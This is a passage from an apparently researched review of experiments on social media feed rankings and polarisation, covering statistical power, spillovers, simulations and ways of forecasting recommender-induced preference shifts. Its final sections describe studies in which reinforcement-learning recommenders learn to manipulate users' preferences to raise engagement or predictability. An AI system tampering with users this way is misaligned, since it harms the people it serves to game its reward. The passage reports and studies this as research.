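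User experience became slightly worse, mainly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant. They also note that both rankings showed people posts from accounts they did not follow. Diverse Approval did this too, without a measurable effect on user experience, so unfamiliar accounts can't be the whole explanation.

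The alternative rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about opponents' support for violence. For support for violence, the 95% interval runs from about −0.015 to +0.055 SD, so a meaningful reduction is unlikely. The interval for news knowledge is wider, from about −0.11 to +0.07 SD, so a modest change in either direction remains possible. Even Add News, which its designers hoped would make people better informed, did not significantly improve scores on the headline quiz. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

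### Time on each platform

Stray and colleagues report that the rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but increased time on X by 0.32. Participants averaged only about 5.6, 1.8 and 3.0 minutes a day on these sites, so the changes are between 7% and 11%. The researchers conclude that a socially better ranking does not necessarily reduce engagement.

These figures are meant to cover all five rankings, but they are almost identical to those for the two bridging arms alone, probably because the statistical model compares people who began treatment on the same date, and most of the control group had the bridging arms' start date. A simple average of the five arms gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, so not every ranking that aims to reduce hostility increased time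 on X.

### Pooling and correction for ten outcomes

The researchers planned in advance to pool the results from the five rankings, so they did not choose pooling because it gave a significant result. The pooled analysis tests whether rankings designed by informed researchers reduce polarisation on average. But no platform would use the average of five rankings, and the pooled result doesn't show which one a platform should adopt.

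The results don't show that the two rankings with significant effects on polarisation work better than the other three. If every ranking truly reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD, each arm would have had about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, so we would expect one or two significant results out of five. The largest difference between any two arms is 0.033 SD, roughly 1.6 times its standard error. All five estimates point towards less polarisation, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they share a control group. If the control group happened to become slightly more polarised, all five rankings would appear to help.

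The pooled effect on polarisation has a p-value of about 0.02, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten outcomes. It is also not significant under a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false findings. The decline in user experience has a p-value of about 0.002 and is significant under both corrections. By these standards, the evidence that the rankings made social media slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they made people less polarised.

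A strict correction may be too harsh, because the designers of four of the five rankings specifically aimed to reduce polarisation, and the results from X already suggested that re-ranking could do so. It is reasonable to think the rankings probably reduced polarisation a little, but another experiment of this size could easily find no effect. Among participants who had not used X before the rankings changed, the estimated fall in polarisation was only 0.015 SD and not significant. That group was too small to show whether the effect depends on using X.

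### From 17,095 installs to 3,739 final surveys

Most of the people who installed the extension never answered the final survey.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Began the screening survey | 255,449 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Kept the extension for at least a week (main sample) | 9,386 |
| Responses to the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Responses to the final survey in January | 3,739 |

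Only 53% of the 9,386 participants in the main sample, or about 5,000 people, answered at least one later survey. The estimate for polarisation depends on their answers, so the full sample size is somewhat misleading for the survey results. Stray and colleagues suspect that many people removed the extension because they were confused about when they would be paid.

The losses in the first week can't have biased the comparison between arms, because everyone kept an unaltered feed for at least 14 days after signing up. The losses do affect whom the results apply to, since people who keep a stranger's software on their computer may be unusually patient or trusting. The main sample was also 62% Democratic or leaning Democratic.

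Later dropout is more worrying, because a ranking could have driven some people away. The share who answered a later survey was almost the same in the treated and control groups, and no arm differed from control by more than about two percentage points. Different kinds of people could still have left each group, for example if one feed lost its angriest users and another lost its most bored ones. Stray and colleagues found that characteristics such as education, party and initial polarisation predicted survey response equally well in both groups. This makes serious bias less likely but can't rule out differences in characteristics they did not measure.

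The surveys also provide little information about how the effect developed. The two bridging rankings began on 6 September, but the other three began in October and did not reach Facebook until 21 October, about a week before the pre-election survey opened. The main analysis estimates one effect for both later surveys, so it doesn't show whether polarisation kept falling or returned towards its earlier level. Stray and colleagues argue that the effect would be stable by the end because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months, but this argument applies only to the January survey.

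### The phone problem

The extension worked only in a desktop browser, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants had to report that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer, so someone could qualify even if the extension left 70% of what she saw unchanged.

The real share may have been much lower. The extension recorded about 8.5 minutes of active use a day across the three platforms, while just over half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. People often misjudge their screen time, and the 90 minutes could include other platforms. Even so, the new rankings probably changed only a small part of what many participants saw. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser and recorded an average of 44 minutes a day there.

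Applying a ranking on phones might therefore have a larger effect, as Stray and colleagues expect. But ten times the exposure may not produce ten times the effect, because people may respond less to each additional post.

### How the effects compare with other attempts

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, changed people's Facebook feeds through subscriptions to news outlets rather than an extension. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey, at the end of which some were offered subscriptions to up to four liberal or four conservative outlets. About half of those who received an offer accepted at least one. Around two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Those offered outlets from the opposing side were less polarised than those offered outlets from their own side, by 0.03 SD among everyone assigned and by 0.06 SD among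 people who subscribed because of the offer. Their political opinions did not detectably change.

This compares two kinds of news, so it doesn't show how either group differed from people who kept their usual feeds. Levy found signs that the opposing outlets caused the difference, but advised caution because people in the control group were more likely to finish the study. Facebook's algorithm also showed people fewer posts from an outlet they had newly subscribed to if it was on the opposing side.

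One-off treatments can have larger effects. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies and found that they reduced hostility by an average of 5.4 points, though the effect decayed within two weeks.

| Intervention | Thermometer measure | Change in points | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down (Piccardi and colleagues) | Warmth to the other party | +2.11 | The day after a ten-day study |
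| Opposing news instead of like-minded news (Levy) | Gap between the parties | −0.58 | After about two months |
| Five rankings pooled (Stray and colleagues) | Gap between the parties | −1.48 | Up to about four months into treatment |
| 77 treatments (Holliday and colleagues) | Hostility to the other party | −5.4 | Decayed within two weeks |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because a gap can narrow without anyone feeling warmer towards the other side. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.48 points with the 0.96-point effect on people who subscribed in Levy's experiment, but the effect on everyone assigned, 0.58 points, is the closer equivalent.

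The main argument for changing the ranking, despite its small effect, is that a platform can apply it to every user every day, whereas a conversation or a corrective message ends. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) quotes Sean Westwood, the senior author of the review of 77 treatments, who argues that individual efforts face "a powerful, unending tide" as long as politics and the media reward outrage. A ranking could change some of those rewards. But neither extension experiment measured people's attitudes again weeks after their feeds returned to normal, so the effects might fade as quickly as those of other treatments once the ranking stops.

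### How many people such an experiment needs

Small effects require very large samples. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, using only a survey at the end. For two groups of equal size, the number they need is:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For an effect of 0.027 SD, this gives 15.68 ÷ 0.000729, or about 21,500 people per arm.

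A survey before the experiment reduces this number greatly. Most of the variation in polarisation consists of long-standing differences between people, and researchers can remove much of it by adjusting for each person's first answers. If those answers have a correlation of r with the final ones, the required number becomes:

people per arm with a baseline survey = people per arm without one × (1 − r²)

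The experiment needs about 4,100 people per arm if the correlation is 0.9, which makes the multiplier 0.19, and about 7,700 if it is 0.8. The correlation for a single thermometer question may be closer to 0.8, since a one-point difference in warmth beforehand predicted a difference of about 0.8 points ten days later in the experiments on X. An index of several questions contains less noise, so 0.9 is plausible for the Ranking Challenge. The Ranking Challenge's standard error was 0.012 SD, compared with roughly 0.03 SD for about 5,000 people without a baseline survey, which implies a correlation of around 0.9.

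Even with that precision, the Challenge had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.027 SD. Researchers who want the result to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten outcomes would need about 6,900 people per arm instead of 4,100. If the true effect is half as large, the required sample sizes quadruple.

Recruiting participants for these experiments is expensive. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 and ended with 3,739 final surveys from 17,095 installs. At the same rates, comparing one new ranking with a control, with 4,100 final surveys in each group, would take about 37,500 installs and nearly $900,000. A larger budget may not be enough, since the team found that it had used up most of the participants US market research firms could supply for several weeks. A platform could assign millions of its own users to different rankings without recruiting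 anyone, though it would still have to persuade thousands of them to answer surveys.

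## Measuring effects that pass between users and creators

A platform that randomly assigned millions of users to different rankings could measure a tiny effect precisely and still be wrong about what would happen if it changed the feed for everyone. People on social media read each other's posts, argue, and copy what seems to work, so a new ranking may also affect people whose own ranking stayed the same. Comparing individuals usually misses these effects, called spillovers, along with any that occur only when a whole community changes together.

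### What individual randomisation assumes

Comparing a treated group with a control group gives the full effect of a feed only if each person's outcome depends on her own feed and nobody else's. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. If zᵢ is the feed assigned to person i and Yᵢ is her final attitude, the assumption for n people is:

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that social media experiments routinely violate the assumption that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, because users supply much of what other users see. Someone on a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found through the algorithm and shared. When Nyhan and colleagues moved like-minded sources down in participants' Facebook feeds, the available posts still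 came largely from people whose own feeds had not changed.

A new ranking can also affect users by changing what creators post. If an experiment covers 1% of a creator's audience, she has no reason to post differently, but she might if the whole audience moved to the new ranking. Norms may take even longer to change. People learn which insults are acceptable by watching what others get away with, and a few thousand scattered participants can't change what anyone learns this way.

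The best-known measurement of a spillover on Facebook comes from a nationwide US voting experiment, in which some users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that this produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and a further 280,000 through users' friends. The experimenters could estimate the spillover because they also tracked the friends of treated users, which most experiments on feeds do not do.

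Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect experiments on individuals to understate collective effects more often than they overstate them, and warn that there is no simple way to correct for this afterwards. Internet companies have known about this problem for years and have developed group-based designs for testing their own products, but the academic partnership with Meta randomised individuals.

### How far spillovers could enlarge a small effect

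Suppose a new ranking directly changes each person's attitude by d, and each person also takes on a fraction s of the average change among her contacts. If everyone gets the new ranking, everyone changes by the same amount, x:

x = d + s × x, so x = d ÷ (1 − s)

The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. If s is 0.3, giving everyone these rankings would reduce it by 0.027 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.039 SD. Researchers experimenting on individuals scattered through the network would still measure 0.027 SD, because their contacts change treated and untreated participants by the same amount, which cancels out when the two groups are compared.

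The 0.3 is an illustrative assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the voting experiment, 82% of the extra votes were indirect. An s of 0.82 would raise the effect from 0.027 to 0.15 SD, but people probably copy a friend's visible act of voting more readily than they absorb her slightly warmer feelings about the other party. If people react against changes in their friends, spillovers would shrink the effect, and an s of −0.3 would reduce it from 0.027 to 0.021 SD. A complete reversal would need another mechanism, such as creators of hostile posts posting twice as much because they lost reach.

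Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if platforms adopt them, partly because of network effects and creators' incentives. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiment did not measure either factor.

The formula also limits how much spillovers can explain. A direct effect of zero stays at zero however strongly people influence each other, and a direct effect of 0.01 SD would need an s of 0.95 to reach 0.2 SD. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, the null results from Facebook don't rule out a large collective effect. But such an effect would require that the experiments missed a direct effect, that attitudes spread very strongly between people, or that the effect comes mainly through something the experiments held fixed, such as what creators post.

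### Assigning whole groups to a feed

The usual remedy is to randomise groups of people who influence each other. In graph cluster randomisation, researchers map who is connected to whom, divide the map into clusters with many internal connections and few between them, and assign each cluster to one feed. Companies still work on the method. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), for example, is about clusters designed to contain spillovers.

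Real networks do not divide cleanly. Suppose a fraction q of each person's connections lead outside her cluster, to people with either feed in equal proportion. In the simple model above, the difference between treated and untreated clusters is:

measured effect = d ÷ (1 − s × (1 − q))

If s is 0.3 and 40% of connections lead outside, the experiment would give an estimate of 0.027 ÷ 0.82, or 0.033 SD. This is closer to the true total of 0.039 SD but includes only about half of the spillover. If q is 1, the formula gives d, the result of randomising individuals.

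Clusters are also expensive, because people in the same cluster tend to change together and each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by this factor:

sample multiplier = 1 + (people per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

The previous section estimated that detecting 0.027 SD takes about 4,100 people per arm with a good baseline survey. With clusters of 100 people and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, so the experiment would need about 12,200 people per arm, in 122 clusters. The people in each cluster also have to be friends with each other, so researchers can't simply recruit them through a survey company.

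Existing communities make natural clusters. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to one field experiment that used Reddit's separate forums and another that randomised municipalities. A forum has its own moderators and habits, so an experiment that changes the ranking for everyone in it can detect a shift in norms. But its members also belong to other forums and carry their habits between them. Municipalities overlap less in membership but differ more from each other, and a country may have too few of them for an experiment to detect a small effect.

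A platform can also introduce a new ranking in stages and compare the places that have it with those still waiting. Researchers have used Facebook's original spread across American college campuses in this way to study mental health. Facebook did not choose the order of campuses at random, so the early ones may have differed in other respects. Randomising the order would remove that problem. Staggered rollouts are useful for measuring slow changes because the first places can have the new ranking for a year or more, but the comparison ends once everyone has it.

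These designs capture creators' incentives well only if the groups match creators' audiences. A national commentator whose followers are spread evenly over 50 regions loses little if the platform ranks hostile posts lower in two of those regions. She will probably carry on as before, so the experiment won't show how she would respond if the change applied everywhere. A local newspaper with most of its readers in one test region has much more reason to adapt.

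### What ranking teaches creators

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in a Harvard journal, argues that research on persuasion has neglected how feeds affect what people post. It describes engagement-based ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, so people who post learn which ones spread and the supply of information gradually changes. A feed might therefore have little measurable effect on any one reader over three months and still make public debate worse over several years.

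The argument is plausible, and it explains how the Facebook null results could coexist with serious harm. But it can easily become unfalsifiable, because any null result on readers is compatible with it. To test it, researchers need to measure what people post, sampling from everything posted on the platform, including posts that hardly anyone saw. If they sample from feeds, greater amplification of the same hostile posts will look like an increase in the number being written.

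Supply can change because creators behave differently or because different creators do the posting. Researchers can separate the two:

change in hostile share = sum over creators of [old share of posts × change in hostility rate] + sum over creators of [change in share of posts × new hostility rate]

Imagine a platform where a calm creator and an angry one each write half the posts. At first, 10% of the calm creator's posts and 50% of the angry creator's are hostile, which makes 30% of all posts hostile. A year later, the calm creator writes 40% of all posts, and 20% of hers are hostile. The angry creator writes the other 60%, and half of those are still hostile. Now 38% of all posts are hostile. Of the eight-point increase, five points come from the calm creator's change in style and three from the angry creator's larger share of posts. Clementson's account allows for both effects, but only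 the change in style shows individual creators learning from the feed.

The decomposition doesn't show that ranking caused either change. To test whether it did, a platform could choose half its political creators at random, rank their hostile posts lower for every viewer, and compare what the two halves post over the following six months. If he is right, the treated creators would write fewer hostile posts than the others. If they wrote just as many, creators would seem to respond less to ranking than he supposes, at least over six months.

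Creators compete for the same space in users' feeds, which is another source of interference. When treated creators' hostile posts move down, hostile posts by the untreated half may move up to replace them. If treated creators lose 20% of their views and untreated creators gain 10%, the experiment compares groups whose incentives differ by 30 percentage points. If the rule applied to everyone, no creators would gain views this way, so this design could easily overstate the effect of a general change. Assigning all creators who cover a subject to the same group would reduce the problem but leave far fewer units to compare.

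Experiments can also vary payment and feedback. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that withdrawing advertising revenue from a type of content would probably reduce its production, and that changing a platform's forms of social feedback could also alter incentives. One experiment might show half of a platform's creators how many readers from both political sides found a post useful, alongside the usual count of replies. Because the ranking would not change, the experiment would show whether creators respond to information about their audience even when their reach stays the same.

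### Experiments on purpose-built platforms

Researchers who build their own platform can control who influences whom. The platforms built so far are small and artificial, and they differ in how much participants can affect one another.

On the YouTube-like site in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, by Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025), no participant's choices changed what anyone else saw. The researchers created the recommendations by rearranging real YouTube data. Four experiments with 8,883 people in total covered gun control and the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose others from the balanced or slanted recommendations described earlier. They watched for 23 minutes on average.

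The slanted recommendations changed what people chose but hardly changed their attitudes. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals picked by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12 points. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, but only two groups in one experiment changed significantly, by 0.03 and 0.05. The choice of opening video had larger effects on moderates' attitudes, so the survey questions could detect persuasion. A fourth experiment assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and also found little effect.

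These results are good evidence against the idea that a slanted set of recommendations converts most viewers in one sitting. They provide no evidence about small vulnerable groups or about what happens when viewers discuss the videos with friends.

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) let one group of participants shape another group's feeds in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, which also appeared at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026. In the first stage, 497 Americans upvoted, downvoted or skipped posts. Each of six topics had 12 posts, half for a claim and half against. In the second stage, 995 new participants rated their opinion on each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts, and rated it again. Three topics were matters of value, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that later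 proved true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

The votes from the first stage determined the posts in four of the five feeds:

- random, with no use of votes;
- engagement-based, with the posts that had most votes of either kind;
- personalised engagement-based, with the posts that the reader's own political side had most often voted up;
- bridging, with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes;
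- "intelligence-based", with posts that the other side had voted up and the reader's own side had passed over.

The researchers measured consensus by how much the variance of opinions fell, and accuracy by how much the squared error of the predictions fell. They drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from the roughly 200 who had seen each feed, and calculated how often a group from one feed did better than a group from another. The table gives this percentage averaged over three topics, where 50% means no difference between the feeds.

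| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement-based | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement-based | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement-based ranking but less than random posts did. The intelligence-based feed beat three of its rivals on accuracy and lost clearly to ordinary engagement-based ranking. Burton and colleagues describe these results as partial support for their hypotheses, which under their preregistered rule required a score above 51% against at least one rival. A feed with no distinctive effect would meet this low bar about four times in five, failing only if it finished last or nearly last of the five feeds.

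The percentages are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the 10,000 groups all reuse the same 200 or so people. If two feeds had identical effects, chance differences between the people assigned to them would make the score on a single topic about equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. Averages over three topics would then fall outside the 33% to 67% range about a third of the time. Only the 17% and 80% results are far outside that range, and one such result among twelve comparisons would be unsurprising.

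*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), a statement about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, concludes that small algorithmic changes can have large effects. The effects are large only relative to the variation between groups. Averages of 100 people vary much less than individuals do, so the advantage in individual accuracy over personalised engagement-based ranking, which the paper gives as 0.82 SD, is roughly 0.06 SD relative to the variation between individuals.

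The finding about users' impressions is firmer. Participants rated posts in the personalised engagement-based feed as more insightful than those in any other feed, and upvoted them more. The same feed came last on consensus and on both measures of accuracy. The belief results are uncertain for the reasons above, but they illustrate why upvotes can't replace a test of what people learned.

### A feedback loop between participants

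In the experiment by Burton and colleagues, influence ran only from the first group to the second, whose own votes changed nobody's feed. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a site where each participant's choices affected what later participants saw. Each visitor saw ten articles about one event, labelled by political leaning, clicked on one, and reported whether she would like or share it. The site then updated the order for the next visitor. For each political group's list, the popularity an article gained from a click was:

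popularity gained = (1 + η × h) × (1 − λ × o)

Here h is 1 if the visitor would like or share the article and 0 otherwise, and o is 1 if her political group differs from that of the list's readers and 0 otherwise. The reward for active engagement is η, and the degree of personalisation is λ.

The main experiment compared a neutral ranking (η = 0, λ = 0) with one where η was 100 and λ was 1. Under the second ranking, an article that someone liked or shared gained 101 times as much as one they only clicked on, and each group's list depended only on that group's activity. The 1,534 participants each did four tasks, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Their visits formed 24 separate chains of about 253 visits each, three for each topic under each ranking.

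Under the neutral ranking, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of 10. Under the engagement-based ranking, they fell to 5.5 on the right's list, and the most right-wing articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. Clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side increased by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. An earlier experiment with 432 people and randomly ordered lists suggests why. Nearly half of participants with strong views on either side said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists. The preferences of people with strong views therefore counted for more and moved articles up the lists that less extreme readers saw.

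This is a spillover from the most active users to everyone else on their side, and an experiment that changed individual users' lists in isolation could have missed it. But the site measured clicks rather than attitudes. The two features also changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The study's effective sample size is also smaller than its number of visits. Visits in one chain are not independent, since early clicks determine what later visitors see, so the proper unit of analysis is the chain. With three chains per ranking for each topic, the smallest p-value that the researchers' test could give for any one topic is 0.05. D'Ignazi and colleagues found the same pattern of significance when they grouped consecutive clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but blocks from the same chain still share a history. A dozen chains for each topic and ranking would have been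 more convincing than more visitors per chain.

*Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, the ROC HCI research group's summary of its own experiments, reports that adding random items to recommendations weakened the feedback between what people saw and what they believed, and that participants became more open to differing views. This is a possible remedy for such feedback loops, though it may work less well where users can scroll past the random items.

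### Simulated audiences

An agent-based simulation replaces the participants with simple programs that follow rules for reading, posting and changing their opinions. Researchers can change the ranking for a whole society, simulate ten years, and repeat this a thousand times with different settings. Pappalardo and colleagues note that such studies are reproducible and can serve as a first check before an expensive experiment. They also note that the studies depend on strong assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected effects.

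In a simulation, the assumed rule for how agents change their opinions can determine whether a ranking increases or reduces polarisation. For example, suppose two agents hold opinions of 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and a new ranking shows each the other's posts. If each agent moves a tenth of the way towards the other's opinion, they end at 4.2 and 5.8, and the ranking has reduced polarisation. If each moves away by the same amount, they end at 3.8 and 6.2, and the ranking has increased it. Starnini and colleagues review models that produce polarisation through several mechanisms, including distancing from others' opinions, biased reading of evidence, and the influence of algorithms. A simulation that reproduces a polarised society therefore doesn't show which of these mechanisms operates in a real one.

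D'Ignazi and colleagues went further than most by estimating their agents' behaviour from the first experiment and comparing the simulation with the second. Simulated and observed results correlated at 0.88 for both extremism and polarisation across the eight combinations of topic and ranking, and at 0.97 for the distribution of clicks. This is real validation, because the simulation had to predict how new people would behave under a changing ranking. Part of the agreement comes from stable facts, such as people preferring articles from their own side under any ranking, which a simulation could reproduce even if it were wrong about the ranking's effect. But the simulation also predicted the relative increases between the two rankings. In the simulations, personalisation increased polarisation more than the engagement reward did, but nobody has yet tested the two separately on people.

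Language models can make simulated users much more detailed. Traditional agents represent an opinion as a number, while a language model can read a post, write a reply, and play a creator who changes her style after a week of poor results. Researchers could use such agents to look for unexpected problems before a launch, such as creators learning to disguise insults in the compassionate language that a bridging ranking rewards.

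Fluent replies are weak evidence that the agents change their minds as people do. A model may give every simulated Republican nearly the same opinions, or make its characters more reasonable and attentive than real users. The language-model accounts in the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues responded to posts far more often than most real users do, and an error like that could dominate the results of a simulation of engagement. Small errors also accumulate when thousands of agents spend simulated months reading each other's posts.

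A serious test of a simulation would check whether it can predict the results of field experiments. It should predict almost no effect on attitudes from Facebook's chronological feed, a shift of about 0.12 SD from switching on X's algorithm, and a fall in polarisation of about 0.03 SD from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Published results may already be in the language model's training data, so a fair test needs unpublished results. The simulation's errors would also have to be smaller than the effects it predicts, which can be as small as 0.03 SD. Hardly any field experiments have measured spillovers between users or changes in what creators post, so researchers have very little data for checking simulations of these effects, even though this is where they need simulations most.

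## Predicting preference shifts before a recommender is deployed

Field experiments measure a feed's effects on people who have already used it. A company launching a new recommender would prefer to know in advance whether it will cause a preference shift, a change in what users want or value that results from what the recommender shows them. There are theoretical reasons to expect some recommenders to cause such shifts, and there is a method for forecasting them, but nearly all the evidence on both comes from simulated users.

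### Why changing users can raise a system's score

The weighted-sum rankings described earlier predict how a user will respond to each post. Some recommenders instead use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns the strategy that earns the most reward. A system has a long horizon if its reward is total engagement over many recommendations, and a short horizon if only the response to the current recommendation counts.

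Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. It might drive unpredictable users away or change the interests of those who stay. The system has an incentive to do this, in the technical sense, whenever doing so would raise its score, even if nobody intends it.

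Such a strategy takes time to pay off. For example, a left-wing user might click on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If seeing eight right-wing posts irritated her so much that she then clicked on 75% of left-wing posts, showing her those eight first, followed by 22 left-wing posts, would get an average of (8 × 0.1) + (22 × 0.75) = 17.3 clicks. Over the first ten recommendations, however, this strategy would get only 2.3 clicks, compared with 4 from showing only left-wing posts. It moves ahead at the 15th recommendation, so a system rewarded only for the next click would have no reason to adopt it.

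Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that a system exploits user tampering when it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

They trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each user received 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. For users who leaned left or right, the system learned a strategy with three phases. It first tested their tastes, then mostly showed them posts from the opposing side, although these got few clicks. In the second half it mostly showed posts from their own side, which they were now more likely to click on. The centrist user could not be polarised in this simulation, and the system showed that user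 centrist posts. The same three phases appeared with simulated users the system had not been trained on.

The simulation shows that an algorithm can find and use a way of polarising people if one exists, but not that one exists, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the rule that opposing posts polarise users. They based the rule on research that found such a backlash, but in Levy's Facebook experiment, people offered news from the opposing side ended up less polarised than people offered news from their own.

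Tampering also added little to the system's reward. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The small difference also suggests that a platform might be able to rule out tampering without losing much reward.

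### Why a short horizon is not a complete remedy

Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for slow strategies like the one above, but it can create others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A short-horizon system will keep choosing clickbait because its reward doesn't include the later loss of trust. A longer horizon would include that loss, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

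A recommender can also shift preferences as a side effect of ordinary learning, without any incentive to do so. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) mathematically model a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed, although those tastes move towards whatever it recommends. The more heavily the system relies on what it has already learned, instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise preferences.

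A system designed to pursue only immediate reward may also act in ways that increase its future reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation often spread, because learners that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores when the selection took place. Even without this selection, one algorithm cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five, although it was set to ignore future rewards.

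Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for a month and keep the one with the most engagement. Each version may predict only the next click, but choosing this way favours versions that change users in lasting ways, if those changes raise engagement within the month.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it more accurate and shifted users' interests faster and further. They stress that they built the shifts into the simulation, since showing users a topic always increased their interest in it. As a remedy, they kept moving learners between separate groups of users so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but failed in the news simulation.

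### Forecasting preferences from past choices

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a four-step method for estimating preference shifts before launch, using records that platforms already keep of what each user saw and chose. The method represents an item's features as a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences as a list of the same length, u. The item's value to the user, xᵀu, is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists.

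1. **Infer hidden preferences from choices.** This requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Here the probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the feed × exp(β × xᵀu), where β measures how consistently the user picks what she values. If two equally common items have values of 1 and 0, she picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 4.
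2. **Learn how preferences change.** A neural network takes a user's history and estimates her next preferences. The choice model turns these into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users really chose. Nobody has to write a rule for how preferences change.
3. **Simulate the new recommender.** The new system produces a feed for a user with a known history, and the trained model generates her choice. The computer adds both to the history and repeats the process. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of her preferences.
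4. **Compare the forecast with "safe shifts".** These are changes in preferences that the evaluators are willing to trust.

A second network deals with users whose tastes the old recommender has already influenced, a problem that weakened the YouTube experiment with counterfactual bots. It estimates a user's initial preferences from her history, and the simulation can then begin from those.

### Measuring the distance from a safe shift

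To compare the forecast with a safe shift, Carroll and colleagues use this formula:

D = Σ E[xᵀu − xᵀu_safe]

For each item the user chooses under the new recommender, the formula takes the item's value under the preferences the recommender produced, u, and subtracts its value under the safe preferences, u_safe. Σ adds up these differences over time, and E averages over the possible outcomes.

Suppose items have two features, politics and gardening, and a user chooses a purely political post, (1, 0). The new recommender has given her preferences of (0.9, 0.1), but her safe preferences would be (0.4, 0.6). The post is worth (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9 to her now and would have been worth 0.4 under her safe preferences, so D is 0.5.

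D can be negative and its parts can cancel out, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the same user next chooses a gardening post, (0, 1), the difference is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and D for the two choices together is zero, even though her preferences are as far from the safe ones as before. A measure that compared the two sets of preferences directly would avoid this problem, and Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs.

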